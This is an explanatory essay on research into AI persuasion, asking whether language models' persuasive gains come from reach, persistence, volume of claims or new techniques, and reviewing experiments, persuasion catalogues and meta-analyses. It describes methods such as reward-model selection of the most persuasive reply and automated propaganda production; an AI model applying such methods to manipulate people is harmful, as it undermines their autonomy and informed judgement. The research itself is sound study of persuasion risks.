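# Whether AI persuasion gains come from scale and persistence or from new persuasive methods

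## What separates scale, persistence and new methods?

AI persuasion is the use of a computer system to change what people think or do by communicating with them. Today the system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language. It can write a leaflet or a social media post, and it can also argue with one person at a time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters in four experiments with nearly 19,000 text conversations. The AI systems shifted opinions further than any of these groups did, and their effect on small donations to a charity was more than three times that of the canvassers.

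Researchers and developers disagree about where AI's persuasive power comes from, or will come from. A persuader can achieve more by addressing more people, returning to the same person, saying more each time, or using a better method.

In an October 2023 post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman forecast AI "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to strange outcomes but, as Fox News noted, did not elaborate. The post also did not specify how such a system would persuade, so the forecast could be fulfilled by a system that only talks faster than any human or by one that has discovered new persuasive methods. In a 2025 interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about AI persuading people accidentally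 than about an intentional takeover. Accidental persuasion can happen without any new technique if many people consult the same system often.

Influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience, have needed people to write the posts and keep the fake accounts active. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expect language models to take over much of that work, which would let existing propagandists do more and bring in new ones who could not afford it before. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) describe a possible effect of persistence, in which increasingly human-like systems may form ongoing relationships with their users and gain persuasive power from those relationships.

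Others expect attention and existing attitudes to limit all of this. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, think that most people will keep consuming little political news and that it will remain difficult to change opinions lastingly at scale. Simon and Altay, in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, likewise point out that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool.

These expectations could all be right at once, because they concern different things. Altman's forecast is about how strongly a system can persuade the person it is talking to. Goldstein and colleagues are mostly concerned with the cost of producing text, and the sceptics with how many people pay attention and how long the effect lasts.

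### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

To measure a persuasive effect, researchers randomly assign participants either to receive the persuasion or to join a control group, ask everyone for an opinion, and subtract the control group's average from the other group's. Because assignment is random, the groups differ in age, politics or stubbornness only by chance.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, asked British adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a language model. The 2026 experiments on experts used the same scale. In those experiments, the control group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral topic, so any shift that comes merely from chatting or from considering the question a second time cancels out when the groups are compared.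 Adjusting for each person's first rating can also make a small effect easier to detect, because people start from very different positions.

Effects are measured in percentage points. An effect of 2 points means that the average rating ended 2 points higher on the 100-point scale than in the control group. Everyone could have moved a little, or one person in ten could have moved 20 points, so the figure is not the share of people who changed sides. For donations, the scale runs from none to all of a £1 bonus, so one point is one extra penny per participant. The size of an effect also depends on who takes part. In *The levers of political persuasion*, the average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed with the statement and so had more room to move. Figures from two experiments are comparable only if both describe the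 same sort of audience.

A static message is a fixed text that the recipient cannot answer, whereas in a conversation the persuader can respond to objections, drop arguments that aren't working and explain a point again. Hackenburg and colleagues tested both formats with GPT-4o. A 200-word message moved readers by 6.1 points, and conversations moved participants by 2.94 points more. The interaction may not explain all of this difference, because the conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns, so participants also spent longer on the subject and probably read more about it. Most comparisons of AI with people have the same problem, because they also change several things at once.

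### From one person's opinion to overall influence

These experiments guarantee exposure, because they pay people to read or to chat. Outside a survey, exposure is half the problem. The political scientist John Zaller separated two steps in 1992: a person must first receive a message and can only then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, apply both steps to chatbots. In the same spirit, Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* treats mass impact as a matter of how persuasive a message is per person and how many people it reaches. With repetition and time added, overall influence becomes a product of four factors:

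**overall influence = people reached × contacts per person × effect per contact × share of the effect that lasts**

The result comes in person-points, where one person-point is one person moved by one point.

An invented example shows how wider reach can add far more to total persuasion than a stronger message. Suppose a message reaches 1,000,000 readers once and moves them by 2 points on average. Ignoring how long the effect lasts, that is 2,000,000 person-points. Rewriting the message so that it moves the same readers by 3 points raises the total to 3,000,000, while sending the original message to ten times as many readers raises it to 20,000,000. The rewritten message would have to move the original million readers by 20 points to match that. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 15.9 points for a whole conversation with an AI that used the most persuasive combination of model,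 instructions and training they could find.

Differences in durability can change which message has the larger effect. If the stronger message in the example retains a fifth of its effect after a month and the weaker one retains two fifths, the weaker one then has the larger effect, at 800,000 person-points compared with 600,000.

The multiplication is least reliable for repeated contacts, because ten contacts have ten times the effect of one only if each works as well as the first. If each works half as well as the one before, ten contacts with the 2-point message move a reader by just under 4 points, not 20. The factors also depend on one another. A campaign that widens its audience usually takes in people who care less about the subject, so the average effect may fall as reach grows. The total also doesn't show how the change is distributed. Moving a million people by 2 points gives the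 same total as moving a hundred thousand by 20, but the consequences for a close vote could be quite different.

### More people, more contacts or more content

Writers on AI persuasion use "scale" for more than one of these factors, and arguments go wrong when the meaning shifts halfway through.

Scale can mean reach, the number of people who see and attend to a message. Reach is easy to confuse with output. Goldstein and colleagues describe a researcher who trained a publicly available model on posts from the message board 4chan and then published more than 30,000 generated posts there. That figure doesn't measure how many people read the posts, or how closely.

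Scale can also mean more contacts with one person, which is persistence. Fogg's *Persuasive Technology*, an early book on computers as persuaders, listed persistence and the ability to scale as separate advantages of computers over human persuaders. Persistence describes what the persuader does, so it differs from durability, the share of an effect that is still measurable later. A single conversation can have a durable effect without any persistence. A month after the GPT-4o conversations in *The levers of political persuasion*, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. Daily messages, though persistent, could have no lasting effect.

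The third meaning is more content within one contact. It is measured by throughput, the amount of text a persuader can deliver in a given time. In the 2026 experiments, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and began to answer in under a second. A related measure is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. "Volume" is ambiguous because it can mean saying more to each person, which may increase the effect per contact, or saying the same thing to more people, which increases reach but not the effect on each person.

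Model size, which machine learning researchers routinely call scale, is a separate matter. A larger model, which takes more computing power to train, may write better arguments, but it doesn't reach more readers. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in training computation adds about 1.6 points to the effect of a conversation. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that further increases in model size made single messages more persuasive by smaller and smaller amounts.

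### What would count as a new method

A technique is a describable way of persuading, such as citing evidence, telling a story or pointing to what others do. The boldest claim about AI is that it has found, or will find, a principle of persuasion that appears in neither the handbooks of rhetoric nor the research on social influence.

A much weaker claim is that AI uses a familiar technique at a rate no person can match. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, it made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation. That outcome may be beyond human ability, but people have always cited evidence.

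AI could also be better at choosing among known techniques. *The levers of political persuasion* gives an example of this selection. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, a reward model, to predict how far a given reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the persuading system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the participant only the one with the highest predicted effect. Among openly available models, this added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. A human persuader can also think of several replies and pick one, but is unlikely to think of a dozen at every turn and doesn't have the results of tens of thousands of earlier conversations as a guide. Personalisation, which means fitting a message to the recipient's known traits or views, is also selection.

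A new channel differs from a new persuasive method. Goldstein and colleagues list one-on-one chatbots among the novel tactics that language models may bring to propaganda. The format would be new to most propagandists, but a chatbot can use stories, statistics and appeals to the majority that are familiar to any canvasser.

To count as a new method in the strict sense, a technique has to meet two conditions: it lies outside the known catalogues, and its advantage remains when length, speed and number of contacts are matched. Without the matching, sheer quantity could explain the advantage. Without the check against the catalogues, ordinary skill could. Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers hold the right things equal:

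| Explanation | Hold equal | Vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More content per contact | Technique, number of contacts | Words per reply and speed of reply | The AI's advantage shrinks as the limits tighten |
| Better selection | Length, speed, the set of known techniques | Who or what chooses among them | The AI's choices beat people's choices and random ones |
| New method | Length, speed, number of contacts | Whether the persuader uses the unlisted technique | An advantage remains, and independent judges can describe the technique but not find it in the catalogues |
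| Persistence | Total amount of text, technique | Number of separate contacts | Spread-out contacts move people further than a single one, measured equally long after the last |
| Reach | The message | How widely it is distributed | More people attend to it, and the average effect falls by less than the audience grows |

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the first test in 2026. The AI lost its lead over coached debaters once it had to write at human length and speed.

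Some ways of arguing may work only at length, such as answering every objection a person could raise with separate evidence for each. Matching replies at a limit of 50 words would suppress this approach along with the surplus text, and the result would look like proof that only quantity mattered. Under the strict definition, this approach counts as throughput, which is defensible because people know how to answer objections and lack only the time. But a finding of "no new method" then doesn't show that the AI did nothing people could not do.

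Selection is harder to classify, because a reward model favours whatever changed minds in its training data, which could in principle include a technique nobody has named. In the experiments with open models, the replies it picked also contained about one more factual claim per conversation, so part of the gain from selection may have come from the extra claims. To separate the effect of technique from that of the extra claims, researchers would need to compare candidate replies that all make the same number of claims, then closely read the ones the reward model prefers.

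## Are persuasive techniques stable, and does the choice among them matter?

People have been listing persuasive techniques for more than 2,300 years, and the same few ideas keep returning. In experiments, one familiar technique rarely beats another by much. Anyone who doubts that AI will find new persuasive methods can cite both observations, but how much they prove depends on how detailed the lists are and what the experiments compared.

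### What the catalogues contain

Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BCE, names three means of persuasion that speakers create through the speech itself. They can come across as trustworthy (character), put listeners in a certain state of mind (emotion), or prove or appear to prove a point (argument). Druckman (2022) observes in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* that social scientists still study the speaker, what the speaker says and how recipients think, much as the ancients did.

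The psychologist Robert Cialdini drew up a more practical list. He trained in sales, fundraising and similar trades to see how professionals get people to agree, and in *Influence* (1984) he reduced what he found to six principles. People return favours (reciprocity), stick to what they have already said or done (commitment and consistency), follow what others do (social proof), say yes to people they like (liking), defer to experts (authority) and want what is running out (scarcity). In 2016 he added unity, the tendency to favour people we see as part of our own group.

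Request sequences are more specific techniques. Two of them, foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face, apply principles from Cialdini's list. In foot-in-the-door, the persuader starts with a small request that most people grant and follows it with a larger one. The video journal JoVE uses it to illustrate consistency, with the example of a customer who accepts a discounted phone and is then more likely to take the most expensive data plan as well. In door-in-the-face, the persuader starts with a request so large that most people refuse and then retreats to a smaller one. Cialdini and his colleagues explained this technique by reciprocity: the smaller request looks like a concession, so the other person feels obliged to concede something too.

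The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model, which describes two routes to persuasion and predicts when each matters. People who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its arguments (the central route). Others rely on simple cues, such as whether the source seems credible (the peripheral route).

In a 1984 paper, *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, Petty and Cacioppo tested whether adding arguments makes a message more persuasive. Students read either three or nine arguments for a compulsory final exam, and the arguments were either all strong or all weak. When the exam would not affect the students, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak. When it would affect them, nine strong arguments worked better than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments worked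 worse than three weak ones. This suggests that making dozens of claims in one conversation, as an AI can, may help persuade inattentive readers but can make a message less persuasive to attentive readers who find the claims weak.

Whether people follow arguments or party positions doesn't always depend on how hard they think. Druckman describes an experiment in which Kevin Arceneaux and Ryan Vander Wielen gave participants both. On environmental policy, those who thought harder followed the arguments and the others followed their party. On health care, a more prominent issue, even those who put in little thought followed the arguments.

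### The same appeal under different labels

Suppose a nurse writes to someone who has given blood before:

"I have worked on the surgical ward for twenty years. Last month we postponed twelve operations because we were short of blood. Most of your neighbours have given this year. You gave in March, and I hope you will again. The donation van leaves on Friday."

| Part of the appeal | Aristotle | Cialdini | Two-route model |
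|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty years on the ward | Character | Authority | Cue that the writer is credible |
| Twelve postponed operations | Argument, with some emotion | No clear match | Evidence to weigh |
| Most neighbours have given | Argument from example | Social proof | Cue, or evidence that giving is safe and easy |
| You gave in March | Argument from past conduct | Commitment and consistency | Cue, or a reminder of reasons the reader already accepts |
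| The van leaves on Friday | Emotion, through urgency | Scarcity | Cue, or useful information |

The lists overlap heavily. If the nurse had asked for the March donation mainly to prepare the reader for a bigger request, a fundraiser would also recognise the request as foot-in-the-door. But the two-route labels depend on the reader, so the same sentence can be a cue for one person and evidence for another.

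The postponed operations are simply a relevant fact, and Cialdini's principles have no obvious place for one. This is a considerable gap, because much of what AI systems write in persuasion experiments consists of factual claims. Aristotle's three headings of character, emotion and argument are so broad that almost anything a speaker could say fits under one of them. If we used them as the standard, no method could ever count as new, and we would learn nothing about AI. Testing for new methods requires a list detailed enough that a method could be missing from it.

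### The technique stays the same, but the effect varies

A technique can stay in textbooks for decades even if it works better in some places than in others. Request sequences are a clear example because researchers have repeated some of the original experiments almost word for word.

In 1975, Cialdini's assistants asked students on the campus of Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. Some students first heard a much larger request, to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated this experiment to see whether the finding would hold in another country 45 years later. As the team recounts in SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology,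 they approached 410 people at the University of Cologne and made the same requests. Excerpts from the paper on the annotation site Hypothesis (2021) give the share who agreed to the zoo trip in each experiment:

| What people heard first | Arizona, 1975 | Cologne replication |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger request, which they refused | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| A different request of about the same size | 33.3% | 29.6% |
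| Nothing | 33.3% | 37.9% |

In Cologne, the large request raised agreement by 13.4 percentage points compared with asking only for the zoo trip. The gap in 1975 was 20.8 points, but with 72 students in three groups, that was a difference of only five people. The middle row shows that asking twice doesn't explain the result, which supports the idea that people respond to a concession. The researchers left out anyone who agreed to the large request, which probably made the technique look slightly weaker, since those people were the most likely to accept the zoo trip too. The participants were mostly female students who had been willing to stop and talk, so the figures may not apply to people in general.

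The door-in-the-face effect is smaller across many studies than the classic demonstration suggests. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) pooled 89 comparisons of what people agreed to do and 53 of what they did. The technique's average correlation was 0.14 with agreeing and 0.08 with acting. If about half of all participants comply, these correlations correspond to increases in compliance of roughly 14 and 8 percentage points. The effect on verbal agreement did not change over time, while the effect on behaviour grew.

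Door-in-the-face can also backfire, according to experiments described in the University of Texas at Austin's *Popular Door in the Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire* (2013). After refusing an extreme request, people who tended to think abstractly rated themselves as more selfish than concrete thinkers did. Without any request, the two groups showed no such difference. Someone who has just decided that they are selfish may see little reason to grant the next request. If so, consistency, the principle behind foot-in-the-door, would make them less likely to agree.

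Foot-in-the-door has a weaker replication record. In the original 1966 study, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned Californian housewives to ask a few questions about household soap. A few days later, they asked whether a team of men could spend two hours in the women's homes listing their household products. About 53 percent of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22 percent of those who had not been called before. According to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, no later study has matched that effect. A direct replication found that the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country by 2013.

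So the recipes are stable, but a persuader who relies on them can't be sure of the result.

### How much difference the choice of message makes

The widest comparison of techniques is O'Keefe and Hoeken's *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021). They reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, each pooling many experiments on the same question, which together covered 1,149 studies and more than 280,000 participants. Every study compared two versions of a message, such as one with a story and one without, or one with strong arguments and one with weak ones. The analysis excludes studies of whether an earlier message helps a later one, so it does not cover door-in-the-face or foot-in-the-door.

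For each of the 30 choices, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated the average correlation between the version people saw and how much it persuaded them. A correlation of zero means that both versions worked equally well. The median of these 30 averages was about 0.10, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.2 standard deviations between versions. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 25 points, that gap is 5 points.

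These figures measure the difference between two kinds of message, not whether either one persuades. If a story and a table of statistics each move readers by 10 points, the difference is zero even though both worked. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress this because readers have often taken small differences between messages as proof that messages have small effects.

Five points would also be a respectable gain by the standards of AI persuasion research, where selecting among draft replies added less than half as much. But the averages may be too high if researchers were less likely to publish small differences. The median study had 161 participants, whereas O'Keefe and Hoeken say a study needs 780 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. Small studies like these tend to find a significant result only when chance has made the difference look bigger than it is.

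#### Why the better choice on average can still be worse

A campaigner can't tell from an average what will happen next time, so O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated prediction intervals. A 95 percent prediction interval is the range in which the true difference should fall in 95 percent of new studies similar to those already done. The more familiar confidence interval shows only how precisely researchers know the average, and it can be narrow even when results vary greatly between studies.

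Messages with a story, for example, persuade people more on average than messages without one. The average correlation is 0.07 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.11), which leaves little doubt that the average advantage is real. But the prediction interval runs from −0.11 to 0.24, and a negative value means that the message without a story persuades people more. If the true differences follow a bell curve, that would happen in about one application in five.

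The table gives nine of the 30 choices. A positive correlation favours the first version named.

| Choice | Studies | Average correlation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing gains or losses | 165 | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Statistics or a story as evidence | 16 | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Story or no story | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Strong or weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
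| Humour or none | 58 | 0.12 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Adding "but you are free" to refuse, or not | 42 | 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.35 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Disrupt-then-reframe or reframe only | 14 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.35 |

For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval includes zero. Even strong arguments could do worse than weak ones in some settings.

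One of the two exceptions is the amount of evidence. Messages with more evidence should be more persuasive in nearly all similar settings, although the advantage could be anywhere from tiny to substantial. This makes technique and quantity hard to separate, since citing more evidence changes both. It also makes the "saying more" explanation of AI's persuasion gains plausible even without evidence from AI experiments. However, the studies compared messages written for experiments and did not test what happens when a persuader makes 25 claims in a row. Petty and Cacioppo's result suggests that the quality of those claims would matter to anyone who is paying attention.

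Disrupt-then-reframe is the other exception. The persuader says something slightly confusing, then immediately gives a simple reason to agree. In the best-known version, a seller offers a pack of cards for "300 pennies", then says that this is three dollars and a bargain. The technique has the highest average effect of all 30 techniques, but the 14 studies had only about 80 participants each, and a technique that helps sell cards on a doorstep may not change someone's views on immigration.

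#### Knowing the audience helps less than expected

The effect of a persuasive technique remains hard to predict even when the technique is matched to the audience or message. Humour, for example, might help when the audience cares little about the subject, so O'Keefe and Hoeken divided the studies by characteristics of the message or the audience. Under the condition where each choice did best, the correlation typically rose by only 0.06. Combining two conditions raised it by 0.07. Between 97 and 99 percent of the prediction intervals under specific conditions still included zero.

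If broad categories such as sex or level of interest explained when each technique works, a persuader could use them to choose techniques for each person much more effectively. But the studies could test only conditions that earlier researchers had recorded, and only half of the 30 choices had enough data to examine even one. Matching messages to people more precisely might help more. Druckman describes an experiment by Robin Bayes and colleagues that encouraged Republicans in the United States to think about either accuracy, their party or their values, and then showed them a message about climate change. The message was more convincing when it suited the goal they had just been given. Yet Druckman reports Alexander Coppock's finding that people of different parties, ages, education levels and races often respond to political information in the same direction and by a similar amount. Personalisation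 may therefore help, but the evidence gives little reason to expect large gains from knowing someone's demographic group.

### Small differences can still be worth finding

Political advertising is a harder test than most laboratory studies because the messages are made by professionals who want to win. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 randomised experiments, with about 34,000 people, on 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign. On average, watching an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by less than one percentage point. The effects varied little with whether the advertisement attacked or promoted a candidate, who paid for it, whether the viewer was a Democrat or a Republican, or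 how close the election was.

In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that campaigns ran on 617 advertisements from the 2018 and 2020 US elections, with more than 500,000 respondents. They had the complete archive of one testing company, so selective publication can't have distorted the results. Some advertisements worked better than others, and the differences were small but large enough to matter to a campaign. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were poor predictors of which ones would work best, and a feature that helped in one context did not necessarily help in another.

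Campaigners can't easily pick the best advertisement in advance, so they gain from testing. Suppose ten advertisements move viewers by 2 points on average, and their true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. A campaign that picks one at random would get 2 points on average, while one that could measure all ten perfectly and use the best would get about 3.5. Real tests are noisy, so the actual gain from testing would be smaller, but even half of it would raise the effect by more than a third. For a campaign that then shows the advertisement to millions of people, this may be worth far more than the tests cost.

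The wide prediction intervals point to the same possibility. They show that general advice about techniques is unreliable, but also that the gap between two messages can be much larger in a particular case than on average. Someone who could predict which message would work in each case would do better than someone who followed the averages. The data do not show that anyone can predict this, and adding known conditions barely helped. Testing avoids this problem because a campaign can find out that a message works without knowing why.

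### The argument from stability

The case against new persuasive methods can now be put as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have looked for persuasive techniques for more than two thousand years, and the list has hardly changed.
2. The choice among the techniques on the list makes little difference.
3. Therefore, new or better-chosen techniques can't add much, and a large AI advantage must come from saying more, reaching more people or returning more often.

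The first premise is true of broad categories but doubtful for anything more specific. Aristotle's three categories have survived partly because they are so general. Researchers still add to more detailed lists. Barbara Davis and Eric Knowles described disrupt-then-reframe in 1999, and Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual tested "but you are free" in 2000. Salespeople may well have used both long before psychologists named them. Still, researchers' lists were incomplete, since the technique with the largest average advantage in O'Keefe and Hoeken's comparison entered the research literature more than two thousand years after the *Rhetoric*.

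The evidence supports the second premise well for averages but much less well for individual cases, because the prediction intervals are wide and campaigns' tests find that some advertisements work better than others. A persuader could therefore gain from better selection even if no technique is best in general.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a prediction interval covers only new studies that resemble the old ones. The 30 choices in O'Keefe and Hoeken's analysis are those that researchers thought of, found interesting and tested at least ten times. Small differences among them do not set a limit on how well an untried technique could work.

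Preachers, politicians and advertisers have had strong reasons to find persuasive techniques that work, and they have tried a great many. If a simple trick could double the effect of any speech, someone would probably have found it by now. This history is a good reason to doubt that AI will discover such a trick, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could succeed with techniques no human could have tried, such as adjusting every sentence in response to patterns from thousands of earlier conversations.

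A new technique might also lose its advantage as people get used to it. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright (1994) argue that people learn over their lives how persuaders operate and use this knowledge to protect themselves. Once a customer recognises a compliment as a sales tactic, the compliment no longer means the same thing to them. *The Door in the Face Technique*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, similarly warns negotiators that the strategy may become less effective over time if the other side detects it.

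The request sequences provide mixed evidence that persuasive techniques weaken as people learn to recognise them. Foot-in-the-door became less effective in Ukraine between 2003 and 2013, which is consistent with this, but people may also have become warier of strangers for other reasons. Door-in-the-face shows no such decline, even though it has been in psychology textbooks for decades. Many people probably don't notice it when someone uses it on them. If recognition does weaken a technique, an AI that used a different approach with each person would give people less chance to learn its techniques than a television advertisement that everyone sees.

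Another gap in the argument is that the research mostly compares one choice at a time, while a single message can tell a story, cite statistics, answer objections and remind readers that they are free to refuse. O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence on whether the benefits of such features add together. In related research on programmes to change people's behaviour, combining methods sometimes worked better than a single method, sometimes worse, and sometimes made no difference.

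Thirty choices with two options each allow more than a billion combinations, though not all of them would make sense in one message. AI can write many of them at little cost, but testing which ones work still requires human participants. A thousand comparisons with 780 participants each would require 780,000 participants.

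## How persuasive is a single AI-written message?

Writing thousands of messages helps a persuader only if the messages are persuasive. In experiments with static messages, AI text has mostly been about as persuasive as human text, and text from models older than ChatGPT was already nearly as persuasive. How much either kind of text persuades readers depends heavily on the subject and on how researchers measure the change.

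### The early experiments

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared real propaganda with articles written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The real propaganda consisted of six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing its main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of the style, and had it write three new articles.

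In December 2021, 8,221 US adults rated their agreement with one-sentence summaries of the articles' claims. Each person rated four claims without reading anything about them, as a control, and two more after reading an article on each. Agreement was 24.4 percent without an article, 47.4 percent after the real propaganda (23 percentage points higher), and 43.5 percent after GPT-3's versions (19.1 points higher).

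These figures count the people who agreed, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale. The topics also made persuasion easier. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Few readers would have had a firm view on that, and an article reporting it as fact may have been all they knew about it.

Most of GPT-3's shortfall came from a few bad articles. Two of the 18 didn't make the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6 percent, which was no longer significantly different from the result for the real propaganda. Clearer instructions and better-written examples had a similar effect (46.4 percent). When the researchers combined the clearer instructions with the best of three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 percent, higher than for the propagandists. That last comparison favors GPT-3, because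 the researchers chose its best articles using the same survey answers that they then averaged, and they didn't select the propagandists' articles this way. The propagandists' articles were also a weak standard of comparison, since only 38.7 percent of respondents found them trustworthy.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on policies about which many people already have opinions. In November and December 2022, 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a text. Some read an argument written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, while a control group read about an irrelevant topic, such as the history of skiing. In the first two experiments, a third group read an argument by an ordinary person, and a fourth read an AI argument that an earlier participant had picked from a set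 of five.

The table shows persuasive effects in percentage points. The first row measures the share of people who agreed, and the other two measure average support.

| Experiment | AI text | AI text after human selection | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues, six propaganda topics | 19.1 | 21.2 | 23.0 |
| Bai and colleagues, public smoking ban | 3.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Bai and colleagues, assault weapons ban | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

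The third experiment, on a carbon tax and three other policies, had no human writers. There the AI messages moved readers by 3.15 points.

AI and human messages had similar effects in the two direct comparisons, but neither experiment could rule out a modest advantage for one side. For the smoking ban, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 points in favour of the human writers to 2.1 in favour of the AI, a wide range given effects of about 3.5 points. Human selection seemed to help with the smoking ban, and across both experiments it added 0.94 points, a gain that fell just short of statistical significance.

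Readers rated the AI authors as better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than the human authors. The AI messages worked better on readers who thought the author had used facts and logical reasoning, and the human messages worked better on readers who found the author original. These are correlations, and readers may think better of a message's reasoning because it has just convinced them. Still, they suggest that AI and human writers got similar results with a different mix of familiar techniques.

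### What the studies show when combined

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI and human persuaders directly. Some studies contained more than one experiment, so the analysis uses 12 estimates. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a difference of half a point, with an interval from about 1 point in favour of people to about 2 points in favour of AI.

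The average is near zero, but AI probably did better than the human persuaders in some settings and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76 percent of the variation among the 12 results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

The average also mixes two formats. Seven of the estimates are for single messages (two each on health stories, vaccination and public policy, and one from the propaganda experiment), and five are for conversations (four about politics and one about quiz questions). The conversations account for 9,719 of the participants, more than half, so the pooled figure isn't an estimate for single messages alone. The two vaccination estimates also measure how effective readers judged the message to be, which can differ from whether it changed their own minds.

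When considered alone, format made no clear difference to how AI compared with people. But when the researchers adjusted for format, model and subject together, AI did 0.49 standard deviations worse with single messages than in conversations, which would be a large gap. The data can't support such a precise comparison, because no model was tested in both formats on the same subject. For example, the two single-message tests of GPT-4 were about health, and its two conversation tests were about politics. In the same analysis, the GPT-3 models also came out as more persuasive than the GPT-4 models. Hölbling and colleagues warn that with so few studies, the combined analysis may be fitting noise.

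### Why larger models add less and less

The meta-analysis leaves out the largest experiment on single messages, which had more participants than the seven included studies combined. In that experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 24 language models to study the effect of model size. Twenty-two were openly available models from five families, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Because a model's later training could affect its persuasiveness as much as its size does, the researchers gave all 22 the same additional training in following instructions. The other two were commercial models whose size is secret, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

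Every model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten political issues, such as border restrictions or assisted suicide, for a total of 720 messages. In April and May 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 25,982 US adults to read an AI message (75 percent), a human message (5 percent) or nothing (20 percent), then asked for their views on the issue. They divided the people who read AI messages evenly among four classes of model size. The largest class had only the two commercial models and the smallest had 14 models, so about 2,400 people read messages from each commercial model and about 350 read messages from each of the smallest models.

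The messages from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points. The persuasive effect grew with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, at a rate of 1.26 points per unit:

**added effect = 1.26 × ln(parameters of the larger model ÷ parameters of the smaller model)**

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points (1.26 × 0.69), whatever its starting size. Returns diminish because larger models need more extra parameters for the same gain. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters adds as much as going from 150 to 300 billion, which takes more than 20 times as many extra parameters. In direct comparisons, the two commercial models were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

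An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), presented this formula as its main result. A logarithmic curve never stops rising, so a model ten times larger would still gain 2.9 points. For the published version, the researchers tried other curves and found that one with an upper limit fitted best. On that curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters, a hundred times the assumed size of the largest ones tested, would be only 1.25 points more persuasive.

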